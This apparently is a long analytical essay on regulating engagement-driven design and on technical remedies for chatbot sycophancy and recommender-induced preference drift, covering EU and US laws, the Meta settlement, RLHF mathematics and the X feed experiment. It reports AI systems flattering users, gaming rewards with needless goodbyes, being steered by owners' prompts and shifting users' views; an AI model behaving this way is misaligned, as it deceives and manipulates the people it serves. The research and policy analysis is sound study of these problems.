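Besides its general prohibition on manipulative interfaces, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban ten deceptive designs outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Article 17 deals with addictive features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (rewards for using a service day after day) and certain AI interactions. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that companies could largely keep these features if they let users turn them off. The Commission considered switching them off by default for everyone, but decided against it partly because of concerns about business models and consumers' experience.

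According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of these rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that autoplay had changed anyone's behavior.

California's AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September, is stricter but protects fewer people. The local news site DanvilleSanRamon reports that social media companies must stop offering addictive features to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The features include infinite scroll, autoplay and, according to Net Influencer, personalized feeds. The bill began as a complete social media ban for under-16s, but the privacy organization EPIC (2026) worked with lawmakers to turn it into a ban on design features so that children could keep using the platforms.

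### What Meta agreed to change

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The states had alleged that Meta designed features of Instagram and Facebook that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, and that it misled the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes the alleged purpose more strongly, saying Meta was accused of designing the platforms to be addictive to children. The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, which EPIC says showed that the company understood the risks.

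The states claimed, in effect, that Meta wanted people to use its platforms more and knew about the harm. They don't seem to have claimed that it wanted teenagers to become ill or to hold any particular opinion. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Meta called the claims "unsubstantiated" and admitted no wrongdoing.

The judge signed the agreement the same day, and Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026). For users under 18, the company must:

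- limit combined use of Facebook and Instagram to two hours a day, and block access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts these limits
- block notifications by default at night and during school hours
- hide like counts by default
- remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- offer a feed that isn't personalized.

Meta will pay up to $18 billion over ten years. Tech Policy Press reports that $12 billion of this is guaranteed. The rest depends on whether rivals, which EPIC identifies as TikTok and YouTube, accept similar restrictions. If they do, the daily limit for Meta's teenage users will fall to one hour.

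Meta must make these product changes whatever its purpose was. It would have to lock out a 15-year-old after two hours even if it could prove that it never meant anyone to scroll compulsively. The states sued in 2023 and spent almost three years building a case about what Meta knew. That evidence probably helped bring about the settlement, but a legislature could have ordered the same changes without it.

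### Testing the lists on steering and drift

New York's list would have covered some of the 2025 failures, at least for users under 18. It bars the kind of flattery that GPT-4o produced. Its ban on letting engagement override guardrails might have applied to Grok's antisemitic posts in July, which xAI blamed partly on an instruction to be engaging. The list would also have prohibited Grok 4 from searching for Musk's views and presenting them as its own opinion.

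But the February and May edits to Grok's prompt don't seem to contain any forbidden feature. An instruction to ignore sources that criticize Musk and Trump doesn't make a chatbot flatter anyone, pretend to be human or encourage secrecy. The news assistant's owner could likewise keep the slant against the driving charge by having the assistant write "critics warn" instead of "I think".

Banning manipulative techniques may not weaken steering much either. In the Google DeepMind experiments, telling a chatbot to use them did not make it significantly better at changing people's views on policy.

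Interface rules have even less effect on the news assistant, because it sends six stories each morning and has no infinite scroll to remove. California's restriction on personalized feeds would matter more if the law covered the assistant. In the drift version, the system learns from each user's history which stories bring that person back, and the restriction would stop it from doing this for users under 16. But the owner's slant can be the same for everyone, so it would remain even in a feed with no personalization.

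A ban on endless scrolling should weaken drift somewhat on services that use it. A page that ends gives people a moment to stop, and shorter sessions give the ranking model less behaviour to learn from. Barring an AI companion from acting hurt when a user wants to leave removes another way of holding attention. But these bans leave the objective unchanged. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that addictive patterns predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models. If they are right, a company barred from using one pattern still has a reason to look for another.

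### Unlisted substitutes

Banning one feature can lead a system to substitute another, as the earlier example of a chatbot with several candidate answers shows. The candidates could also include a frightening answer that exaggerates what the charge will cost and scores 6 for engagement, between the balanced answer's 5 and the flattering one's 7. An operator with no view about the charge will serve the flattering answer because it scores highest. If a law bans flattery, the system will switch to the frightening answer and still not serve the balanced one.

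More generally, suppose the system picks whichever answer has the highest engagement *E* from a set *A*, and a law removes a set of answers *B*. The best remaining score can't be higher than before:

max *E*(*a*) over *A* without *B* ≤ max *E*(*a*) over *A*.

In this simple model, a ban either lowers engagement or leaves it unchanged. But this doesn't guarantee that the new winner is less harmful than the old one. An operator who gives enough weight to slant gets the slanted answer with or without the ban.

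Substitutes can also be hard to predict. When Meta trained its chatbot to earn heart reactions, the chatbot began adding needless goodbyes, which a legislature probably would not have thought to list in advance.

A daily time limit is harder to evade, because it caps part of what the company is trying to increase. Once a teenager has reached a two-hour limit, an angrier feed can't gain any more minutes that day. But it can still bring the teenager back the next day, and teenagers who normally spend 40 minutes a day never reach the limit. The limit also doesn't prevent manipulation by a slanted prompt, which works from the first minute.

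Lawmakers have tried to keep their lists up to date. New York's attorney general can add features by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, and a true but frightening story might do neither. The European Commission could update its rules on deceptive and addictive design through delegated acts, which change parts of a law without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and would extend it to the whole list of banned commercial practices, online and offline. The EU proposal also bans conduct that undermines compliance, which might stop a company from bringing back streaks under another name, but a new way of holding attention wouldn't obviously count as evasion. Regulators would also struggle to keep up with a company that changes its model every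 few weeks.

### Flattery is harder to check than autoplay

Anyone with a phone can see whether a video starts by itself, but recognising sycophancy takes judgement, and New York's law doesn't define it. A tutoring chatbot that tells a discouraged 12-year-old "you're getting better at this" might be flattering or simply correct. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says several categories leave open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The clause on engagement covers overriding safety guardrails, but the law doesn't define those either, so the clause does little to restrict a company that has few of them.

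Chatbots are also so unpredictable that full compliance may be impossible. OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically against sycophancy, but it still flatters users sometimes. New York's prohibition applies to flattery "at any point" in a conversation. A rule that set a maximum score on a published test would be easier to enforce, although developers would train their models to pass that test.

A company facing large penalties may prefer to exclude young people altogether. The Business Council said that New York's bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about California's definition of addictive features. Exclusion could do some harm. Scientific American (2026) reports evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher well-being than those who don't use it. But this is a correlation,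 which may exist partly because teenagers with more friends have more reason to use the apps.

Restrictions for children also leave out most of the people who could vote on a driving charge. The EU's off switch would be available to adults, but they would have to find and use it. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares it to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported action on addictive design wanted these features off by default. That default would especially help with drift, because someone whose views have changed gradually may never notice anything to switch off, and may even like the feed better than before.

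### The case for clear rules

Domínguez de Olazábal points out that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive designs, yet they have continued to spread. She blames the complex legal assessments that regulators have needed to establish unfairness. The Commission's TikTok investigation took a great deal of this work and has so far produced only provisional findings. A regulator enforcing a ban on autoplay could test the app in an afternoon, and the company would know beforehand what it had to remove.

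The argument for banning features is strongest for those that are easy to see and of little use to anyone, such as fake notifications. Users lose almost nothing when these are banned, even if companies find replacements. Personalized feeds are a harder case because they help people find things they enjoy as well as keeping them on the service.

### No measured effects yet

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of any of these restrictions. New York's law hasn't taken effect, Meta has until late February 2027 to change its products, and the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The Commission's impact assessment forecasts that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

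Once platforms comply with California's age limit, researchers could use it as a natural test. They could track how the gap changes between 15-year-olds, who lose infinite scroll and autoplay, and 16-year-olds, who keep them. Usage records would be enough to measure time spent, but finding out whether the ban reduced preference drift would also require surveying both groups about their views before and after it took effect.

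## Changing the system's objective and shortening its horizon

A ban on flattery or endless scrolling leaves a company with the same reason to hold people's attention. Engineers have tried to remove that reason by changing what training rewards, or by preventing a system from being rewarded later for changes it makes to users now. Some of this work deals with chatbots that learn to agree with people, and some with recommender systems that learn to make people more predictable.

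### How mild approval becomes strong agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot's rewards come from a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF makes a chatbot more sycophantic.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that the driving charge will cost a commuter £2,000 a year. An answer either agrees with this (*A* = 1) or corrects it (*A* = 0). Before tuning, the chatbot gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*). Tuning raises the reward *r* but penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution to that trade-off is

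π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*,

where β measures how hard the developer optimizes and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*,

where the covariance is over the original model's answers. Agreement rises if agreeing answers are over-represented among the answers that score highest. If the original model almost never agrees with the mistake, the covariance is close to zero and tuning has little to amplify.

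Light optimization increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Comparing averages is not enough when optimization is heavy, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh all the rest.

Raters with a mild preference for agreement can produce a chatbot that nearly always agrees, because the reward model learns its scores from their choices. In the standard model of pairwise choice, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.5 higher. If the original chatbot agreed with the £2,000 claim 40% of the time and all agreeing answers score the same, the tuned chatbot will agree 64% of the time when β is 2 and 89% when β is 5.

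Counting how often agreement wins can be misleading, though, because the average log-odds determine which way light tuning shifts the chatbot. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average then favours correction, so light tuning makes the chatbot more accurate.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion or "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other questions, the same procedure made sycophancy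 less common.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because those who hold a mistaken belief like to see it confirmed. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons like the one behind GPT-4o's flattery are a particularly risky source of feedback.

### A penalty for agreeing

The same mathematics gives a correction. The researchers consider all the tuned chatbots that agree with false claims no more often than the original model did, and find the one that differs least from the ordinary tuned chatbot. A developer can get it by subtracting λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim, where

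λ = max{0, (1/β) log(*m*₁/*m*₀)}.

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) over the original model's agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the example, λ is about 0.5, which cancels the advantage raters gave agreement and brings the rate back to 40%. If the reward model already favours correction, λ is zero and nothing changes.

Nobody has yet trained a chatbot with this exact penalty. Shapira and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy when a system chose among several answers. The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult because a chatbot can endorse a view by selecting which facts to mention. Training against an unreliable detector may also teach the chatbot to exploit the detector's mistakes.

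The developer also has to know which claims are false. Hostility to the charge isn't a false claim, so the penalty wouldn't apply to a chatbot that had learned to echo it. The method is therefore better suited to mistaken beliefs than to changed preferences.

### Whether the preference data are to blame

The correction stops tuning from adding sycophancy but leaves whatever the original model already had. Most of the sycophancy may come from that original model, according to Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and validated people who asked for advice.

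Fine-tuning on example answers comes before preference training. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The table shows how often each model sided with the user on matters of opinion, where 50% would be neutral.

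| Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

OLMo 3's tendency to agree about politics increased most in the last stage of training, which is surprising because that stage rewards answers a program can check.

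To trace the source, the researchers looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Example answers and preference data activated it to a similar degree, but training used 7 to 43 times as many example answers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because artificially strengthening the pattern made two of the models much more sycophantic but hardly affected OLMo 3.

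The paper doesn't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data also activated the sycophantic pattern more than the rejected ones did. The study also can't show what happens when a company trains a finished chatbot further on ratings from its own users, as OpenAI did.

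In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human preferences. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer of the pair 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Some of this preference is harmless, because people should prefer a chatbot that agrees with them when they are right. But when users made invalid moral claims, ordinary people voting on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries to represent diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer in such cases.

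These findings are compatible with the mathematics, which only describes what follows if raters favour agreement. Raters seem to favour it weakly and unevenly, but enough optimization can amplify a weak preference. A developer who fixes only the preference data may leave most of the sycophancy in place.

Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria. The Meta team asked a language model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded answers to users that "validate their views". The team then trained copies of a small Llama model, some to emphasize one of 20 such values and some to suppress it. Models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it, and the difference was in the same direction for every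 value. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones gave mixed results. Still, a well-meant sentence in the judge's instructions can cause drift even when no human rater is rewarding flattery.

### Telling a chatbot not to flatter

The cheapest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this on six models with yes-or-no questions from debate websites. They followed each question with a remark such as "It is probably the case" or "It is probably not the case", which contains no evidence. Their score is

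*S* = log₁₀ [P(yes | user leans yes) / P(yes | user leans no)].

A score of 0 means the user's leaning makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model is ten times as likely to answer yes when the user leans that way. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64, which means it was roughly four times as likely to do so.

The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" made Llama more sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict users who sounded certain, and the instruction strengthened that tendency. In general, the instruction helped least when users sounded most certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest.

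A longer prompt worked better. It gave the models ten worked examples of considering how they would answer if the user had leaned the other way. This brought most scores close to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when checked, still responded to real evidence. But Haiku's score fell to −0.37 for the most certain users, meaning it was less than half as likely to say yes to those who leaned yes as to those who leaned no. The models gave one-word answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would still slant a longer reply.

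Training can do more than prompting, even on questions without a correct answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for personal conflicts. The model lists other people affected by the user's conduct, writes ten possible replies, and judges whether each person would find each reply acceptable. Training then favours replies judged acceptable to all of them. On posts where Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the share of replies that sided with the writer fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. The rate at which the model endorsed plans to harm someone fell from 34.4% to 3.4%.

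This approach could suit the news assistant. A reply about the driving charge would have to be acceptable to people living beside busy roads as well as to commuters. But the model generates both these people and their views, so it may misrepresent groups it has little information about.

Giving a chatbot information about its user can also undo some of the benefit of training. In the Meta study, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer who tests a chatbot without such profiles may underestimate how often it will agree inappropriately with users once it has stored information about them.

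### Hidden incentives and myopia

Researchers were studying similar problems in recommenders before chatbots became popular. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system that predicts clicks can improve either by learning what users like or by changing users until they are easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users hidden if the training method can't detect that changing them improves the system's predictions, and revealed if it can.

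The usual way to hide such an incentive is myopia. A system that plans ahead maximizes

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ sets how much later rewards count. A myopic system has γ = 0, so it gains nothing by investing in a more profitable user tomorrow.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopia works with a game in which a system repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

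| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. Cooperating is therefore like giving up a click today to make the user more predictable tomorrow. A truly myopic system should always defect, and simple myopic systems did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the systems now learned to cooperate, although each copy was still trained to maximize only its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate did better over several rounds, so the outer loop copied them. Larger populations failed in this way more often because they were more likely to include an unusually cooperative copy at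 the start.

Myopia can also fail without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs with γ = 0. It tended to repeat its choices, so it mostly saw the results of cooperating after having cooperated and defecting after having defected, and cooperating looks better when judged on those cases alone.

In a simulated news feed, population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further. The effect appeared only in recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, so the problem may get worse as recommenders improve. The researchers tried moving each copy of the recommender between groups of users, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but failed in the news feed.

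### How companies undo myopia

A company can recreate the outer loop by hand. Suppose the news company trains ten versions of its assistant, each only to get the next click. It tests each version for a month and ships the one with the most return visits. The versions differ by accident in how angry they make people, and angry people come back more often. The company will tend to ship a version that makes people angrier, even though none of the versions planned to do so.

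Shapira and colleagues have a formula for choosing the best of several answers, and the same algebra applies to choosing among versions. If a company draws *N* versions at random and keeps the best, the expected change in any trait *g* is

*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*ᴺ⁻¹),

where *U* is the share of possible versions that score no better. Suppose the versions' effects on anger and on return visits both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. Picking the best of ten for return visits then raises anger by about 0.46 standard deviations on average. If the company builds the next ten versions from the winner, the anger can accumulate.

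To keep the whole process myopic, a company would have to ignore long-run engagement when it retrains models, chooses settings, approves launches and pays bonuses. Few companies would agree to that, and an outsider would struggle to check that a company was complying. The company would also lose useful information, since people may stop using a service because it is bad.

A short horizon isn't enough to prevent drift even without such leaks, because some drift increases the system's reward immediately. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that optimized only the next response pushed users' tastes in the same direction as one that planned ahead, though less strongly.

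### Charging the system for changing people

The same 2022 paper proposes estimating, before anyone uses a recommender, how it will change users' tastes, and penalizing changes that look suspicious. A company would first train a model on past recommendations and clicks to predict how users' tastes would develop under the new recommender. It would then compare the predicted changes with "safe" ones.

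Tastes at time *t* are a list of numbers *u*ₜ, and *x*ₜ describes the item that the user chooses. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the item. The distance from the safe path is

*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*u*ₜˢᵃᶠᵉ].

*D* measures how much more people enjoy what they choose than they would have if their tastes had followed the safe path. Someone who has come to love furious stories about the charge but would otherwise have found them tedious adds a lot to *D*.

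Carroll and colleagues used two safe paths, one in which people's tastes never change and one in which they develop as they would under random recommendations. The penalized recommender maximized the sum of engagement measured against people's actual tastes and against their tastes on each safe path.

| Recommender | Actual tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
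| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender had the worst total without a penalty but the best with one, presumably because a system has to look ahead to avoid changing people over time. So planning ahead isn't necessarily harmful, and this kind of penalty may be less effective on a myopic recommender.

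The penalty reduced the long-run recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this drop of about 30% slight, but a company would probably consider it substantial.

These results come from simulated users whose tastes the researchers could read directly, whereas a company would have to rely on predictions. When the researchers trained the penalized recommender on predicted users instead, its true total was still 15.52. But the predictions overestimated the unpenalized long-run recommender's total, putting it at 8.91 when it was actually 6.33. They were much closer for the penalized one, so the estimates were least reliable for the recommender that was most important to detect.

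### Giving no credit for changed preferences

A penalty requires someone to say how far people's tastes may move. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to avoid this by removing the reward for moving them. The paper calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is easy to harm on purpose and its desired state is hard to specify.

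An ordinary system picks the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ), where *U* is its total reward and *Z*ₐ is how the delicate part develops after that action. Under a path-specific objective, it maximizes

*U*(*a*, *Z*_default),

where *Z*_default is how the delicate part would have developed after some default action. When the news assistant considers a furious story, it counts only the clicks it would get if users' views had developed as they would by default. It gets no credit for clicks that it could win by making people angrier first.

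In the researchers' example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. A person is blocking the shortcut, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so, because the shortcut earns 10 points and the long way only 1. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the shortcut. Likewise, the news assistant would have no reason to make people angry, but if a public debate angered them, it would start serving angrier stories.

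The team tested the method in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news feed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Moving systems between groups of users looked promising at first but eventually led to more drift.

Removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't remove its effect on them. A recommender that picked articles at random, with no objective and no learning, still caused some drift because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed their interests faster because it kept showing them the same topics.

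For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and encounter many different influences. But they also describe how this could fail. If the story a mildly annoyed driver is most likely to click also makes the driver furious, a system that optimizes only for clicks will show it. A company could truthfully say that its assistant had no incentive to turn people against the charge, even as opposition among its users kept rising.

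The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Over more than one step, engineers can't determine from experiments alone how much of the reward came from changed preferences, so they have to assume a model of how people change. They also have to observe people's beliefs, at least partly, and someone has to decide on ethical grounds which beliefs are delicate.

### Changes that people want

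Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both methods ignore whether people welcome the change. One author dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, to avoid missing out on so much good food. A recommender that kept this person's tastes on their initial or "natural" path would hinder the change they want. Someone else might enjoy angry news and wish they didn't. These wishes are meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, and clicks don't reveal them.

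They suggest telling people how a recommendation is likely to change them and asking for consent, a little like film ratings that warn about content. They admit that a system could respond by changing people's meta-preferences instead, though these are usually more stable. Asking beforehand at least avoids relying on the approval of someone the system has already changed. But the company would have to predict the change, and the predictions in Carroll and colleagues' simulation were least accurate for the most manipulative recommender.

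Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose lengthening the horizon instead for chatbots that give personal advice. They argue that training on immediate approval produces flattery, and that good mentors and therapists sometimes tell people what they don't want to hear. They call for an optional mode in which the chatbot is rewarded for results over days or weeks, such as less regret and more progress towards a person's goals. Users would choose whether the chatbot simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them, and could overrule its advice.

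This would reduce the reward for flattery but would also reward the chatbot for changing its users. The chatbot could reduce regret by giving better advice, or by persuading people that their bad decisions were fine. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that results weeks later are a sparse and noisy signal, so training tends to rely on whatever is easy to measure, such as engagement. A long horizon seems more defensible for a coach, whom people ask to change them, than for a news feed, which people open to find out what happened.

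### What the owner can still do

All these methods rely on whoever sets the objective wanting to prevent unwanted influence. An owner who dislikes the driving charge could adopt several of them and still keep the system slanted against it.

A path-specific objective removes credit for changing users' opinions. In the earlier example, the chatbot picks the answer with the highest value of engagement + λ × slant. Because slant is a property of the answer, the slanted answer earns its 4 extra points whether or not anyone's opinion changes, and a path-specific objective would leave those points in place. The method would cancel a reward like the one Xia and colleagues used, which depends on how far users' preferences move, but an operator who wanted that movement would have no reason to adopt the method.

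The owner could also use other methods for steering. If the owner replaces the safe path in Carroll and colleagues' penalty with the tastes of someone who hates the charge, the same code will reward the assistant for stories that person would like. The penalty on agreeing with false claims needs a list of those claims, and the owner could add "the charge will reduce pollution" to it. An AI judge could be used the same way, because it will reward whatever its criteria favour.

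Even if a regulator forbade these changes and inspected the training code, the owner could still put the slant in the system prompt.

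## Diverse exposure and the option to switch the algorithm off

Other remedies keep the company's objective but change what reaches the user. Policy debates often treat three of them as one. A service can add sources the user wouldn't otherwise have seen, re-rank the same posts by another criterion, such as civility, or let users turn off personalization, usually in favor of a feed that shows the newest posts first. The news assistant, for example, could include a story from a paper that supports the driving charge, move the angriest stories down, or send everybody the six latest stories.

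### A right to a feed without profiling

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated predictions about a person from their data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) ask platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards the profiled one. They also ask platforms to stop collecting data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is on. Otherwise a company could keep learning what makes someone angry and use it when they switched back.

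A feed without profiling may not be neutral. A company could rank stories by overall popularity, which would still favour furious drivers if most people click on them. A chronological feed avoids this, but companies can make it hard to find. Social Media Today reports that X now uses Grok to rank even the "Following" feed by predicted engagement, although users can still choose chronological order. PiunikaWeb tested the phone apps in February for *X Following feed not in chronological order* (2026) and found that only paying accounts had that choice, though everyone had it on the website. These were a small outlet's own tests, and X may have changed the apps since. The European Commission is examining X's switch to a Grok-based recommender as part of a wider investigation, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

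### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence on leaving a personalized feed comes from an experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran it in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users, 76% of whom were on the default algorithmic "For you" feed and 24% on the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. At the end, 4,965 people answered questions about politics.

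The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
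| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are.

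Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm also made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively. These effects are sizeable for seven weeks on a different feed. They seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

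A small sample doesn't explain the lack of change after switching off. That group was three times as large, so a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations would almost certainly have shown up. But people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who hadn't; for example, they were slightly older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues re-weighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

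### Why the effect outlasts the algorithm

X's algorithm changed whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts were 20% more common on the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while those by news organizations were 58% less common. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had kept it off.

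Those follows also shape the chronological feed. For people who had spent the experiment on the algorithm, that feed would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it did for people who had never switched. Someone who went back to the chronological feed would therefore still see posts by many of the activists the algorithm had introduced. This would explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect on people who had used it before the study. However, this explanation is inferred from two different groups, because the researchers didn't turn the algorithm on and then off again for anyone.

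If the explanation is right, the off switch prevents drift better than it reverses it. A new user who starts on a chronological feed never gets the algorithm's suggestions, whereas someone who switches the algorithm off after five years still follows the accounts it suggested. When users switch it off, a platform could show them a list of the accounts they found through recommendations, with a button to unfollow them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it might not change users' opinions, since people who now oppose the driving charge could stay opposed even if they read nothing more about it.

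The recommender can also retain drift, as in the trial where a platform stayed more engaging after a temporary campaign. A company that offers an off switch but keeps training the recommender on behaviour from the drifting feed would pass some of the drift to users who keep the algorithm on.

### Musk's preferences or users' clicks

The researchers compared one feed with another, so their experiment can't show whether anyone at X wanted its users to become more conservative. Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months and could have ordered a slant. But an algorithm designed only to maximize engagement could have produced the same feed if conservative activists wrote the posts that people reacted to most.

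Some details point to engagement as the explanation. Posts on the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and entertainment accounts gained as well as activists. The algorithm promoted liberal activists about as strongly as conservative ones (3.1 percentage points against 2.8), but only the conservative ones gained followers. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the platform's algorithm favouring right-wing content well before Musk bought it. None of this rules out a deliberate boost as well, and the researchers say the effects depend on the owner's preferences, among other things.

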